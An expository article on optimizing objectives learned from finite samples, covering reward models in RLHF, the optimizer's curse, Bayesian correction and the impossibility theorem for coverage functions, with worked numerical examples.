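# Limits on optimizing objectives learned from finite samples

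## Learning an objective and optimizing it

Optimization from samples is the problem of finding a near-best input to an unknown function from a finite list of inputs and their values, without being able to evaluate any new inputs. People face this problem whenever they fit a model to past records and then use it to make choices, as when a chemist picks the molecule with the highest predicted activity or an advertiser picks the people whose recommendations should spread furthest. In language model training, the fitted function is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Developers fit it to human judgments, then look for responses that score highly or train the language model to produce them. The question is whether an accurate reward model is enough to find good responses.

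Developers mostly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as human raters did. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield stronger language models. Scores on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) roughly predict language model quality at the low end, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Top-scoring reward models often brought no improvement when they were built on a different base model than the language model being trained.

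Part of the explanation is that training can be slow. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely responses, which makes training very slow. A more basic problem is that the response with the highest score may not be a good one, and unlimited training time would not fix this.

### What learning guarantees

The true objective $f$ is the function one wants to maximize, and the learned objective $\hat f$ is an estimate of $f$ fitted to samples. For language models, the true objective is $r^*(x,y)$, the real quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the learned objective is the reward model $\hat r(x,y)$. The training inputs come from a sampling distribution $D$.

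Regret is the true value of a stated comparison, such as the best possible input, minus the true value of the chosen input. The approximation ratio is the true value of the chosen input divided by that of the best possible input. If the best possible input has a true value of 10 and the optimizer picks one with a true value of 8, the regret against the best input is 2 and the ratio is 0.8.

Classical optimization theory often assumes a value oracle, which returns the exact value of $f$ at any input the optimizer chooses. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) instead studies an optimizer that receives only random inputs from $D$ with their exact values. The optimizer must then choose an input whose value is at least a fixed fraction of the best. Its computation time is unlimited, but the number of samples must be polynomial, meaning that it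 grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

Learning theory has a different standard of success. The classic one is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which he designed mainly for yes-or-no functions. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, extended it to real values as "probably mostly approximately correct" (PMAC) learning. From polynomially many samples, the learner must produce an $\hat f$ such that

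$$\Pr_{S_1,S_2,\ldots\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{S\sim D}\big[\hat f(S)\le f(S)\le \alpha\,\hat f(S)\big]\ge 1-\epsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is the share of fresh inputs from $D$ on which the prediction is within a factor $\alpha\ge 1$ of the truth. The outer probability allows for an unlucky training set. With $\alpha=1$, the prediction must be exact on that share of inputs, and the definition reduces to PAC learning. (Balkanski and colleagues put the factor on the other side, as a number of at most 1.) Another version of PAC learning for real-valued functions requires the learner to bring the average absolute error below any chosen $\epsilon$. Balcan and Harvey avoided averages because an average loss does not distinguish a few large errors from moderate errors everywhere.

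All these definitions measure error under $D$, the distribution that produced the training data. This is sensible for prediction, since future cases should resemble those already seen. But an optimizer may select any input, whether or not it resembles the training data, and matching the best input in the data is trivial because one can return that input.

### Functions of sets

Most of the formal results concern set functions, which take a subset $S$ of $n$ elements as input. The optimizer may pick at most $k$ elements. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 elements out of 100, so any realistic data set contains only a tiny fraction of these subsets.

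A set function is monotone if adding an element never lowers its value. For example, the weight of a suitcase is monotone in the set of things packed, but the profit of a chain of shops is not monotone in the set of shops, since one more shop can lose money.

A set function is submodular if an element adds less the more the set already contains. Formally, for every $S\subseteq T$ and every element $i$ outside $T$,

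$$f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\le f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S).$$

Three hitchhikers want a ride in a car with two free seats. Let $f(S)$ be the number of people from group $S$ who get a ride. The first two hitchhikers each add 1 to $f$, and the third adds nothing.

Coverage functions are a narrower class. Each element stands for a set of items, each item has a weight, and $f(S)$ is the total weight of the items that the sets in $S$ cover. Suppose three towns have 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 inhabitants. Radio mast A reaches the first two, mast B the last two, and mast C only the first. Mast A serves 7,000 people and mast B 5,000, but together they serve 9,000, because the second town, which both reach, counts only once. Every coverage function is monotone and submodular, but the car example shows that the converse is false. Each hitchhiker is worth 1 and any two are worth 2, so the sets representing them could not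 overlap. All three together would then have to be worth 3, which they are not.

Monotone submodular functions are easy to maximize fairly well with a value oracle. The greedy algorithm starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the element that raises the value most. It achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63 percent, of the optimal value, and no algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can guarantee more. These functions are therefore a good test case, because if optimization fails on them without the oracle, the general hardness of the problem is not the cause.

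### The naive argument

The case for trusting a learned objective is short. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, state it as the premise behind training on proxy rewards: if the proxy is good, raising the proxy reward should raise the true reward too. Let $\hat x$ be the input that maximizes $\hat f$, and $x^*$ the input that maximizes $f$. Spelled out, the argument runs:

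1. The learned objective is accurate, so $\hat f$ and $f$ differ by at most some small $\eta$.
2. The chosen input is therefore nearly as good as its score: $f(\hat x)\ge\hat f(\hat x)-\eta$.
3. The chosen input has the highest score: $\hat f(\hat x)\ge\hat f(x^*)$.
4. The truly best input has a score close to its value: $\hat f(x^*)\ge f(x^*)-\eta$.
5. Putting these together, $f(\hat x)\ge f(x^*)-2\eta$.

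The conclusion follows if $\hat f$ is within $\eta$ of $f$ everywhere. But steps 2 and 4 use accuracy at two particular inputs, $\hat x$ and $x^*$, while PAC and PMAC learning provide accuracy only on most draws from $D$. Neither input is a draw from $D$. The best input $x^*$ is probably rare under $D$, since otherwise it would have appeared in the data and there would be little left to search for. Accuracy at $\hat x$ is even harder to ensure, because the optimizer chooses $\hat x$ using $\hat f$, which favors inputs whose values $\hat f$ overestimates.

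If only step 4 fails, the optimizer misses the best input but still finds one about as good as its score indicates, whereas if step 2 fails, the input it chooses can be worthless.

A predictor with a small average error can still have a large error on a rare input. Suppose the mean squared error of $\hat f$ under $D$ is $m$, and an input $x$ has probability $p$. That input contributes $p$ times its own squared error to the mean, so its error can be as large as $\sqrt{m/p}$. This limit is useful for a common input, but if $p = 10^{-6}$, a mean squared error of $10^{-6}$ allows an error of 1.

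### One bad score in a million

Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, all equally likely under the sampling distribution. True quality runs from 0 to 1, and the best response has a true quality of 0.9. The reward model scores 999,999 of the responses at exactly their true quality. It scores the remaining response 1, but that response is the only one with a true quality of 0.

An optimizer that picks the response with the highest score from this reward model returns the worthless one every time, so the regret is 0.9 and the approximation ratio is zero. The model still does very well on the usual measures. Its average absolute error is one millionth. It misorders every pair that includes the worthless response and no others, which is two pairs in a million, so its ranking accuracy is 99.9998 percent. A test on 10,000 random responses would find no error about 99 percent of the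 time.

PAC learning lets the user choose $\epsilon$, and an $\epsilon$ below one in a million would rule out the mistake. But the permitted number of samples grows with $1/\epsilon$, so the data set here would be about as large as the whole space of responses. That is feasible for a million responses but not for ordinary text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible single-token response (a word or fragment of a word) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 or 256,000 scores per reward model, depending on the vocabulary. Scoring every two-token response would take more than 16 billion. The ten reward models, all prominent on a public leaderboard, ranked the tokens very differently. The question has no correct answer, so the rankings can't be checked for accuracy,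 but their disagreement suggests that high benchmark accuracy only loosely determines which responses a model ranks highest.

Selecting the bad response every time also requires an optimizer that checks every response. If one response in a million is bad, an optimizer that draws a thousand at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1 percent chance of selecting it. With a million draws, the chance is 63 percent. Gradual training is less likely to be affected at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on responses that are improbable at the start of training, training on either one gives nearly the same language model. Their proof covers a simplified model with exact gradients. The maximum starting probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially with training time, so the protection weakens as optimization continues.

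Training can also move a model away from the region where its reward model was accurate. In a toy experiment with a two-dimensional action space, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the reward model ranked actions well under the initial distribution but lost accuracy as the distribution shifted. True reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model for the new region corrected the problem, and three rounds brought the model close to the optimum. The reward model had only four hidden units, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

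### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for language models, also first learns an objective and then optimizes it. It starts from a base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a language model already trained on text and on examples of good responses. A policy here is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In an example from the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second. Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers or numerical grades, but they never reveal $r^*$ directly. The usual link between the two is the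 Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference in quality:

$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If two responses are equal in quality, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The better response has a 73 percent chance if the difference is 1 and an 88 percent chance if it is 2. The reward model $\hat r$ is the function that makes the observed choices most probable under this formula. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities, and the data cannot determine an absolute level of quality. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying scale. Liu and colleagues list this assumption among the method's open statistical problems.

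Developers then put $\hat r$ to work in one of two main ways. In policy training, they adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximize, averaged over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. The alternative, best-of-N, does not train the language model. It draws $N$ responses from the base policy, scores each with $\hat r$ and returns the one with the highest score.

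Theory on best-of-N makes the gap in the naive argument easy to locate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error on responses from the base policy, and measure success by regret against a better policy. The first quantity is an average over typical responses, while the second depends on the response that selection turns up. What links them is policy coverage, meaning how much probability the base policy gives to the better policy's responses. (The term has no connection with coverage functions.)

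### Three causes of failure

The million-response example assumes a bad score without explaining why it is bad. In practice, an optimizer can go wrong for at least three separate reasons, which need different remedies.

One problem is selection among noisy estimates. Suppose the optimizer has an estimate for every option and each estimate is right on average. The option with the highest estimate still tends to be one whose value was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Here step 2 of the naive argument fails by chance, and more measurements of each option reduce the harm.

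Another limit is information missing from the data. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value for coverage functions, even with noiseless samples and unlimited computing time. More samples of the same kind do not help unless their number is impractically large. The optimizer needs different data or the ability to choose which inputs to evaluate.

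These two causes are easy to confuse from outside because both produce a high score and a disappointing result. A common precaution against noise is to split the data, using one fitted model to make the choice and another to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this works when the estimates are unbiased but can fail badly when they are not. Statistical models commonly pull their estimates towards zero where data are thin, and two models fitted to separate halves of the data will share that bias. A model too simple to capture the true relationship stays biased even with unlimited data. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard method estimated employment gains of around 60 percent.

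The last cause is that errors in the values can make search hard. Here the optimizer can query the value of any set and get an answer within a small fraction $\eta$ of the truth, which is the accuracy the naive argument needs. Trying every set of size $k$ would give an approximation ratio of at least $(1-\eta)/(1+\eta)$, or 98 percent for errors of 1 percent. But step 3 assumes that the optimizer can find the maximum of $\hat f$, and small errors can destroy the diminishing returns that make greedy search work. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, prove that with worst-case errors, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio much better than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of elements, without exponentially many queries. For 10,000 elements, that is about 1 percent of the best value. Even small errors can make exponentially many queries necessary. Horel and Singer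 (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, show this for any error level above $1/\sqrt n$, and recover a constant ratio once the error drops below $1/k$.

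## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each one is right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

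The proof takes two lines. Let $\hat x$ be the option with the highest estimate and $x^*$ the option that is truly best. If the estimates are unbiased, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f(\hat x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x \hat f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \max_x \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]=f(x^*),$$
$$f(x^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for any particular option, so its average can't be lower. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one. Together they show that the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The estimate and the true value are equal on average only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same inequality to decision rules fitted to data and relates the resulting bias to overfitting in machine learning.

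### How the error grows with the number of options

Suppose $n$ options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest estimate then exceeds the true value by the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws.

| Options | Expected maximum | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
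| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The largest error grows slowly with $n$ because large normal errors are very rare. The chance that one error exceeds $x$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, so about $ne^{-x^2/2}$ of the $n$ errors exceed it. That number falls to 1 at $x=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the largest error should be roughly there. This formula grows at the right rate but is too high at any realistic $n$. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it as an approximation unless $n$ is "fantastically large". It is still a valid upper limit on the expected largest error, even if the errors are correlated, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. The limit depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, and the largest error can grow much faster if the errors are heavy-tailed.

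If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the overestimate is $\sigma$ times the figure in the table. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the overestimate by about 50%. Taking four times as many measurements of each option halves $\sigma$, which halves the overestimate.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Equally good options are an extreme case, in which the winner's lead is entirely error. Now suppose the true values also vary, with a normal distribution of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If $s=\sigma$, half of the winner's lead over the average option is real, on average. Each estimate is the sum of $m$, a deviation in true value, and an error. The deviation and the error are independent and have the same distribution, and the optimizer ranks options only by the total, so by symmetry each contributes equally to the winner's expected lead.

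With 1,000 options and $s=\sigma=1$, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest is on average $3.24\times\sqrt2\approx4.58$ above the mean. The winner's true value is on average only half as far above the mean, at 2.29, but this is still better than about 99 percent of the options. More options would raise the winner's average true value further, because it grows in proportion to the winner's estimate.

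In general, the real share of the lead is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this share in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the one that scored best on a small test set if it beat the current version. They also scored every version on 600 separate questions to estimate its true accuracy. When selection used only 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of the winner's lead over the round's average was real, depending on the model and task.

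### Choosing by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one expects the true values to be before seeing any estimates. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates to give each option a posterior mean, which is its expected true value given all the data. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest posterior mean. With normal values and independent normal errors, the posterior mean is

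$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\hat f]=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\big(\hat f(x)-m\big).$$

The correction moves each estimate towards the mean, and moves it further when the noise is larger. If the prior and the noise level are right, the winner's posterior mean is correct on average. The posterior mean already takes all the estimates into account, and those estimates determine which option wins, so learning that an option won adds no information.

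When every estimate is equally noisy, this correction gives a more realistic value for the winner but leaves the ranking unchanged. The winner can change if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option with an estimate of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of 0.4, while an option with an estimate of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 0.8. Picking the highest raw estimate would select the first option, even though its posterior mean is lower.

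The correction also matters when the alternative is to change nothing. Suppose proposed changes to a system lower its accuracy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. By Hu and Tang's formula for independent errors, a change's expected true gain is then positive only if its measured gain is more than 9 points.

### When the prior is unknown or the errors are correlated

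Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian correction on practical grounds, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions). If the prior is wrong, the corrected estimate is still biased. In the example with 1,000 options, someone who believes that $s=2$ when it is really 1 keeps four fifths of the winner's lead instead of half, and still overestimates the winner's value by about 1.4. Someone who believes that $s=0.5$ keeps only one fifth and underestimates it by the same amount.

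The data can help set the prior. The variance of the estimates is $s^2+\sigma^2$, so subtracting the noise variance gives $s^2$, but this requires knowing the noise variance. If $s^2=1$ and the true noise variance is 2, but the analyst believes it is 1, the analyst will conclude that two thirds of the winner's lead is real when only one third is. When repeated measurements vary, the analyst can estimate the noise from their spread. But a fixed reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so scoring it again gives no information about the error.

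Hu and Tang's results suggest that an estimated prior works on average but is unreliable in individual cases. They used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict how much the first accepted rewrite's score would overstate its gain. With 16 test questions, the average prediction was 9.0 percentage points and the average overstatement was 9.1. But in one setting the prediction was 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9, and in another the prediction was 7.0 and the actual overstatement was 12.9. Each of these two comparisons used only four to six rewrites. Over whole runs, using the prior to decide which rewrites to accept did not beat keeping the highest-scoring rewrite.

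Testing on new questions avoids the need for a prior. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 questions that were not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Correlation between errors can make the curse smaller. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so it is biased upward on average. If both options always have the same error, the estimates are too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. Negative correlation makes the curse worse than it is with independent errors.

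An error shared by all the options doesn't affect which one wins, but it can distort a comparison with an option outside the group. In Hu and Tang's setup, every rewritten instruction is compared with the same current version on the same questions. If the current version scored low by chance on those questions, every rewrite looks like an improvement, and testing more rewrites doesn't fix this. Their posterior mean therefore treats the group's average gain separately from the winner's lead within the group. With more rewrites, they attribute more of an unexpectedly high group average to the shared error.

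Errors shared by only some options are more likely to cause a wrong choice than errors shared by all of them. If a reward model overrates all responses in a certain style, those responses will tend to score highest, and a correction that assumes independent errors won't account for this.

### A guarantee that needs accuracy everywhere

The naive argument from the previous section gives a guarantee without a prior. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the chosen option is within $2\eta$ of the best. This holds for any number of options, even if the errors are biased or correlated. The factor of 2 is necessary. With $\eta=1$, options worth 8 and 10 can both have an estimate of 9, and the optimizer may pick the one worth 8, which is $2\eta$ below the best.

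Making every estimate accurate at once is difficult. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and the goal is to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent probability. A single option needs about 384 measurements. With 10,000 options, about 2,100 measurements of each are enough for all the estimates to be that accurate at once with 95 percent probability. That is only five or six times as many per option, but 21 million in total, because every option needs its own measurements.

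A learned objective predicts the values of unmeasured options, so not every option has to be measured. But its average error can be low even when its error on a rare option is large, as the previous section showed. By the limit given there, guaranteeing that no error exceeds 0.1 across a million equally likely options would require a mean squared error of at most $10^{-8}$.

Bastani and colleagues give an example of this problem with unlimited, noiseless data. A treatment's value rises linearly as its level $t$ goes from 0 to almost 1, then drops sharply to zero at $t=1$. If the value peaks at 1 when $t=0.99$, the best-fitting line through the origin has a mean squared error of only 0.0033. But the line is highest at $t=1$, where it predicts 0.995 and the true value is 0.

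People often rely on average accuracy anyway. Bastani and colleagues examined 53 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used a fitted model to evaluate the decisions they recommended. Of these, 25 cited the model's accuracy as a reason to trust the result.

Estimating every option accurately is enough to ensure a good choice, but it isn't necessary. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, the largest overestimate alone averages 3.24, so the guarantee would allow a regret of more than 6, but the average regret against the best option is only 0.95.

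### Overestimated winners and bad winners

A winner can be badly overestimated and still be the best choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the overestimate to regret with a simple identity:

$$\underbrace{f(x^*)-f(\hat x)}_{\text{regret}}=\underbrace{\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)}_{\text{overestimate of the winner}}-\big(\hat f(\hat x)-f(x^*)\big).$$

The first line of the proof above shows that the last term is never negative on average if the estimates are unbiased, so average regret is never larger than the average overestimate. It can be much smaller. With three equally good options, the overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations and the regret is zero. Regret depends only on which option is chosen, so a better estimate of the winner's value reduces regret only if it changes the choice. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected averages were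 the best guide to which option to choose, even where other methods gave better estimates of the winner's value.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) gives an example from automatic prompt optimization, where the task was detecting toxic text in several languages. Over 12 runs, the study tested whether the optimizer had discarded a better prompt than the one it finally chose. Comparing the best test score with the final prompt's score exaggerates the loss, because the best score is the highest of 5 to 17 noisy estimates. When the study picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and compared it with the final prompt on the other half, the estimated loss, or regret, was −0.001, and the interval around it excluded values above 0.011. The prompts were nearly equivalent, so choosing the wrong one made almost no difference.

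Regret is also small when the options differ enough to be easy to tell apart. Smith and Winkler varied the gap between three options while keeping the noise at 1. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had made their original figures understate the disappointment. With a gap of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the optimizer picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With a gap of 3, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the optimizer picks the best option 98 percent of the time. Regret is largest in between, when the differences are large enough to matter but still hard to detect.

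Unequal noise can make the choice itself much worse. Suppose one option is worth 2 and its value is known exactly, while the others are all worth 0 but their estimates have a noise level of 1. With 10 noisy options, at least one has an estimate above 2 in 21 percent of cases, so the wrong option is chosen. With 100, this happens 90 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. This is called over-optimization. Searching more options raises the winning estimate, while the average true value of the choice falls from 1.6 to 0.2 and then to almost zero. A learned objective is prone to the same problem because its estimates are usually less reliable where it has less data. Posterior means can prevent this by shrinking noisier estimates more, and lower confidence bounds can prevent it by subtracting a larger margin from less certain estimates.

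## The impossibility theorem for coverage functions

The optimizer's curse comes from noise, but an optimizer can also fail when every value in its data is exact. Balkanski and colleagues prove this for coverage functions, even though a learner can predict these functions accurately from samples, and the greedy algorithm reaches at least 63 percent of the best value when it can query the value of any set.

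### The definition

Let $f$ be a function on the subsets of $n$ elements, and let the optimizer return at most $k$ of them. A class of functions is $\alpha$-optimizable from samples over a distribution $D$ if a single algorithm works for every $f$ in the class. The algorithm receives polynomially many sets $S_1,\ldots,S_m$, drawn independently from $D$, with their exact values. It must return a set $S$ of at most $k$ elements such that

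$$\Pr_{S_1,\ldots,S_m\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}[f(S)]\ \ge\ \alpha\cdot\max_{|T|\le k}f(T)\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the approximation ratio, $\delta$ plays the same role as in PMAC learning, and the expectation is over any random choices the algorithm makes.

Balkanski and colleagues call optimization from samples possible for a class if it works for at least one distribution and one constant $\alpha$. Requiring success on every distribution would make the task trivially impossible, because one of those distributions always returns the empty set. To prove impossibility under their definition, they have to rule out every distribution, including any designed to help the optimizer.

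Because computation time is unlimited, the algorithm could check the data against every function in the class. If it still fails, the data lack the information it needs.

Finally, the optimizer is judged against the best of all sets of size $k$, even if nothing like that set appears in the data. The sampled sets can be any size, including sizes larger than the optimizer is allowed to return.

### Learnable, but not optimizable from samples

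The evidence that coverage functions are learnable comes from *Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011). The paper first shows that every coverage function has a "sketch", a description of polynomial length that gives the value of every set to within any chosen percentage. The sketch is itself a coverage function on a limited number of items, sampled from the original items and reweighted.

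The learner then tries every possible sketch and keeps one that fits all the samples. A sketch that is wrong on many sets is unlikely to fit a long list of samples, and there are few enough sketches that the samples will probably rule out all the bad ones. For example, if a sketch takes 1,000 bits, about 70,000 samples are enough to eliminate, with high probability, every sketch that is wrong on more than 1 percent of sets. The samples therefore contain enough information to find a good sketch, but trying every sketch would take far too long. The sketches can also be very large. With 1,000 elements and an accuracy of 10 percent, the construction allows up to 2.7 billion items.

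A correct sketch is accurate on every set, including the best one, so an optimizer given one could find a near-best set. But the samples may fit other sketches equally well, and those can be badly wrong about the best set.

Balkanski and colleagues prove that for coverage functions this problem is unavoidable. For any constant $\varepsilon>0$ and any distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio of

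$$n^{-1/5+\varepsilon}$$

from polynomially many samples. This bound uses coverage functions with exponentially many items. If the number of items may grow only polynomially with $n$, the corresponding bound is

$$2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $\Omega$ stands for "at least a constant multiple of". Both bounds fall to zero as $n$ grows, so no constant ratio is possible in either case. The second falls much more slowly. If $n=2^{100}$ and one ignores the constants, the first is about one in a million and the second about one in a thousand.

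The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves roughly $n^{-1/4}$ for all monotone submodular functions, using a distribution designed for the purpose. Coverage functions belong to that class, so the best guarantee for them in general lies between $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/5}$. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the second bound as $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt n)}$, which must be a misprint because it is far below the $n^{-1/4}$ that the algorithm achieves.

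### An example with ten groups

Suppose there are 10 million worthless elements and 1,000 others, which form 10 groups of 100. Each element of the one good group covers a different item. In each of the nine bad groups, all 100 elements cover the same item. Every item has a weight of 1, and the optimizer may pick 100 elements. The good group is worth 100, the most any 100 elements can be worth, while a bad group is worth 1.

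A single element from any group is worth 1, whether it is good or bad. The difference appears only when a set contains at least two elements of the same group. Two good elements are worth 2 together, but two elements of a bad group are still worth 1.

The data consist of 1,000 random sets of 100 elements. About 990 of them are worth 0, and nearly all the others are worth 1. Each group contains 4,950 pairs of elements, and the chance that a random set contains a given pair is about one in 10 billion. Across all ten groups, the chance that any of the 1,000 sets contains two elements of the same group is about 0.5 percent, and the chance that any contains two good elements is about 0.05 percent. So in about 99.5 percent of cases, the data would have been the same whichever group was good.

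A learned objective can fit such data perfectly and still score a bad group as if it were the good one. It would give the right value for all but about one random set in a million, but its highest-scoring set would be the bad group, with a predicted value of 100 and a true value of 1. In the earlier example of one bad score in a million, the error was assumed. Here the data fit all ten possibilities equally well, so no learning method can reliably avoid this error.

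Now suppose we give the optimizer the members of each group but don't identify the good group. Choosing one whole group gives 100 with a probability of one in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 10.9. Taking 10 elements from each group gives 10 from the good group and 1 from each bad group, so the total is always 19. No strategy does better on average. Each chosen element has at most a one in ten chance of being good, so 100 of them include at most 10 good elements on average, and the bad groups can add at most 9. Without this information about the groups, the optimizer can return one of the sampled sets worth 1, but has little chance of finding anything better.

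With a value oracle, the greedy algorithm would reach a value of 100. Every element it adds raises the value by 1, and once it has one element from each bad group, only good elements still raise it.

### Agreement on larger sets

The example doesn't prove the theorem, because more samples would solve it. A random set contains two good elements about once in every 2 million draws, so a few million samples, fewer than the number of elements, would probably be enough to tell which group is good. The theorem allows the number of samples to be any fixed power of $n$, so the chance of an informative sample must shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$.

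Balkanski and colleagues achieve this by making good and bad groups agree on larger sets. If a sample had to contain three elements of the good group to be informative, the optimizer in the example would need about 6 billion samples to expect an informative one. If four were required, it would need about 25 trillion.

This is easy to arrange for submodular functions in general. A bad group can be worth 1 per element up to some limit and nothing more after that, like the car with two free seats in the first section. But as that example showed, a coverage function can't level off if no two elements overlap.

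The bad elements therefore have to overlap from the start, and the good elements have to overlap in a way that looks the same on small sets. The proof builds both from the functions

$$C_p(y)=p\left(1-\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)^{y}\right).$$

This is the average number of boxes that contain a ball after someone throws $y$ balls at random into $p$ boxes. It starts at 1 for one ball and levels off at $p$. Balkanski and colleagues show that some weighted sum of $\ell$ such functions equals $y$ exactly for every $y$ from 1 to $\ell$:

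$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} x_j\,C_{p_j}(y)=y .$$

Some of the coefficients $x_j$ are negative, which a coverage function doesn't allow. Moving those terms to the other side gives two legitimate coverage functions, one for a bad group and one for the good group:

$$b(y)=\sum_{x_j>0}x_j\,C_{p_j}(y),\qquad g(y)=y+\sum_{x_j<0}|x_j|\,C_{p_j}(y).$$

They are equal for up to $\ell$ elements. After that, $g$ keeps growing because it includes the term $y$, while $b$ levels off.

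With $\ell=1$, this is the example above. With $\ell=2$, the solution is $2C_2(y)-C_1(y)=y$, which gives $g(y)=y+1$ and $b(y)=2C_2(y)$.

| Elements from the group | Value if good | Value if bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 101 | 4.00 |

Each element in the good group covers an item of its own and one item that the whole group shares. A bad group covers a total weight of 4, and each new element covers half of the weight the others have left uncovered.

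The extra agreement makes the bad groups more valuable, which helps the optimizer. With 10 groups of 100, an optimizer that knows the groups and takes 10 elements from each now gets about 47, while the best set is worth 110. Larger groups restore the gap. With 100 groups of 10,000 and a limit of 10,000 elements, choosing evenly across the groups gives about 497, while the best set is worth 10,100.

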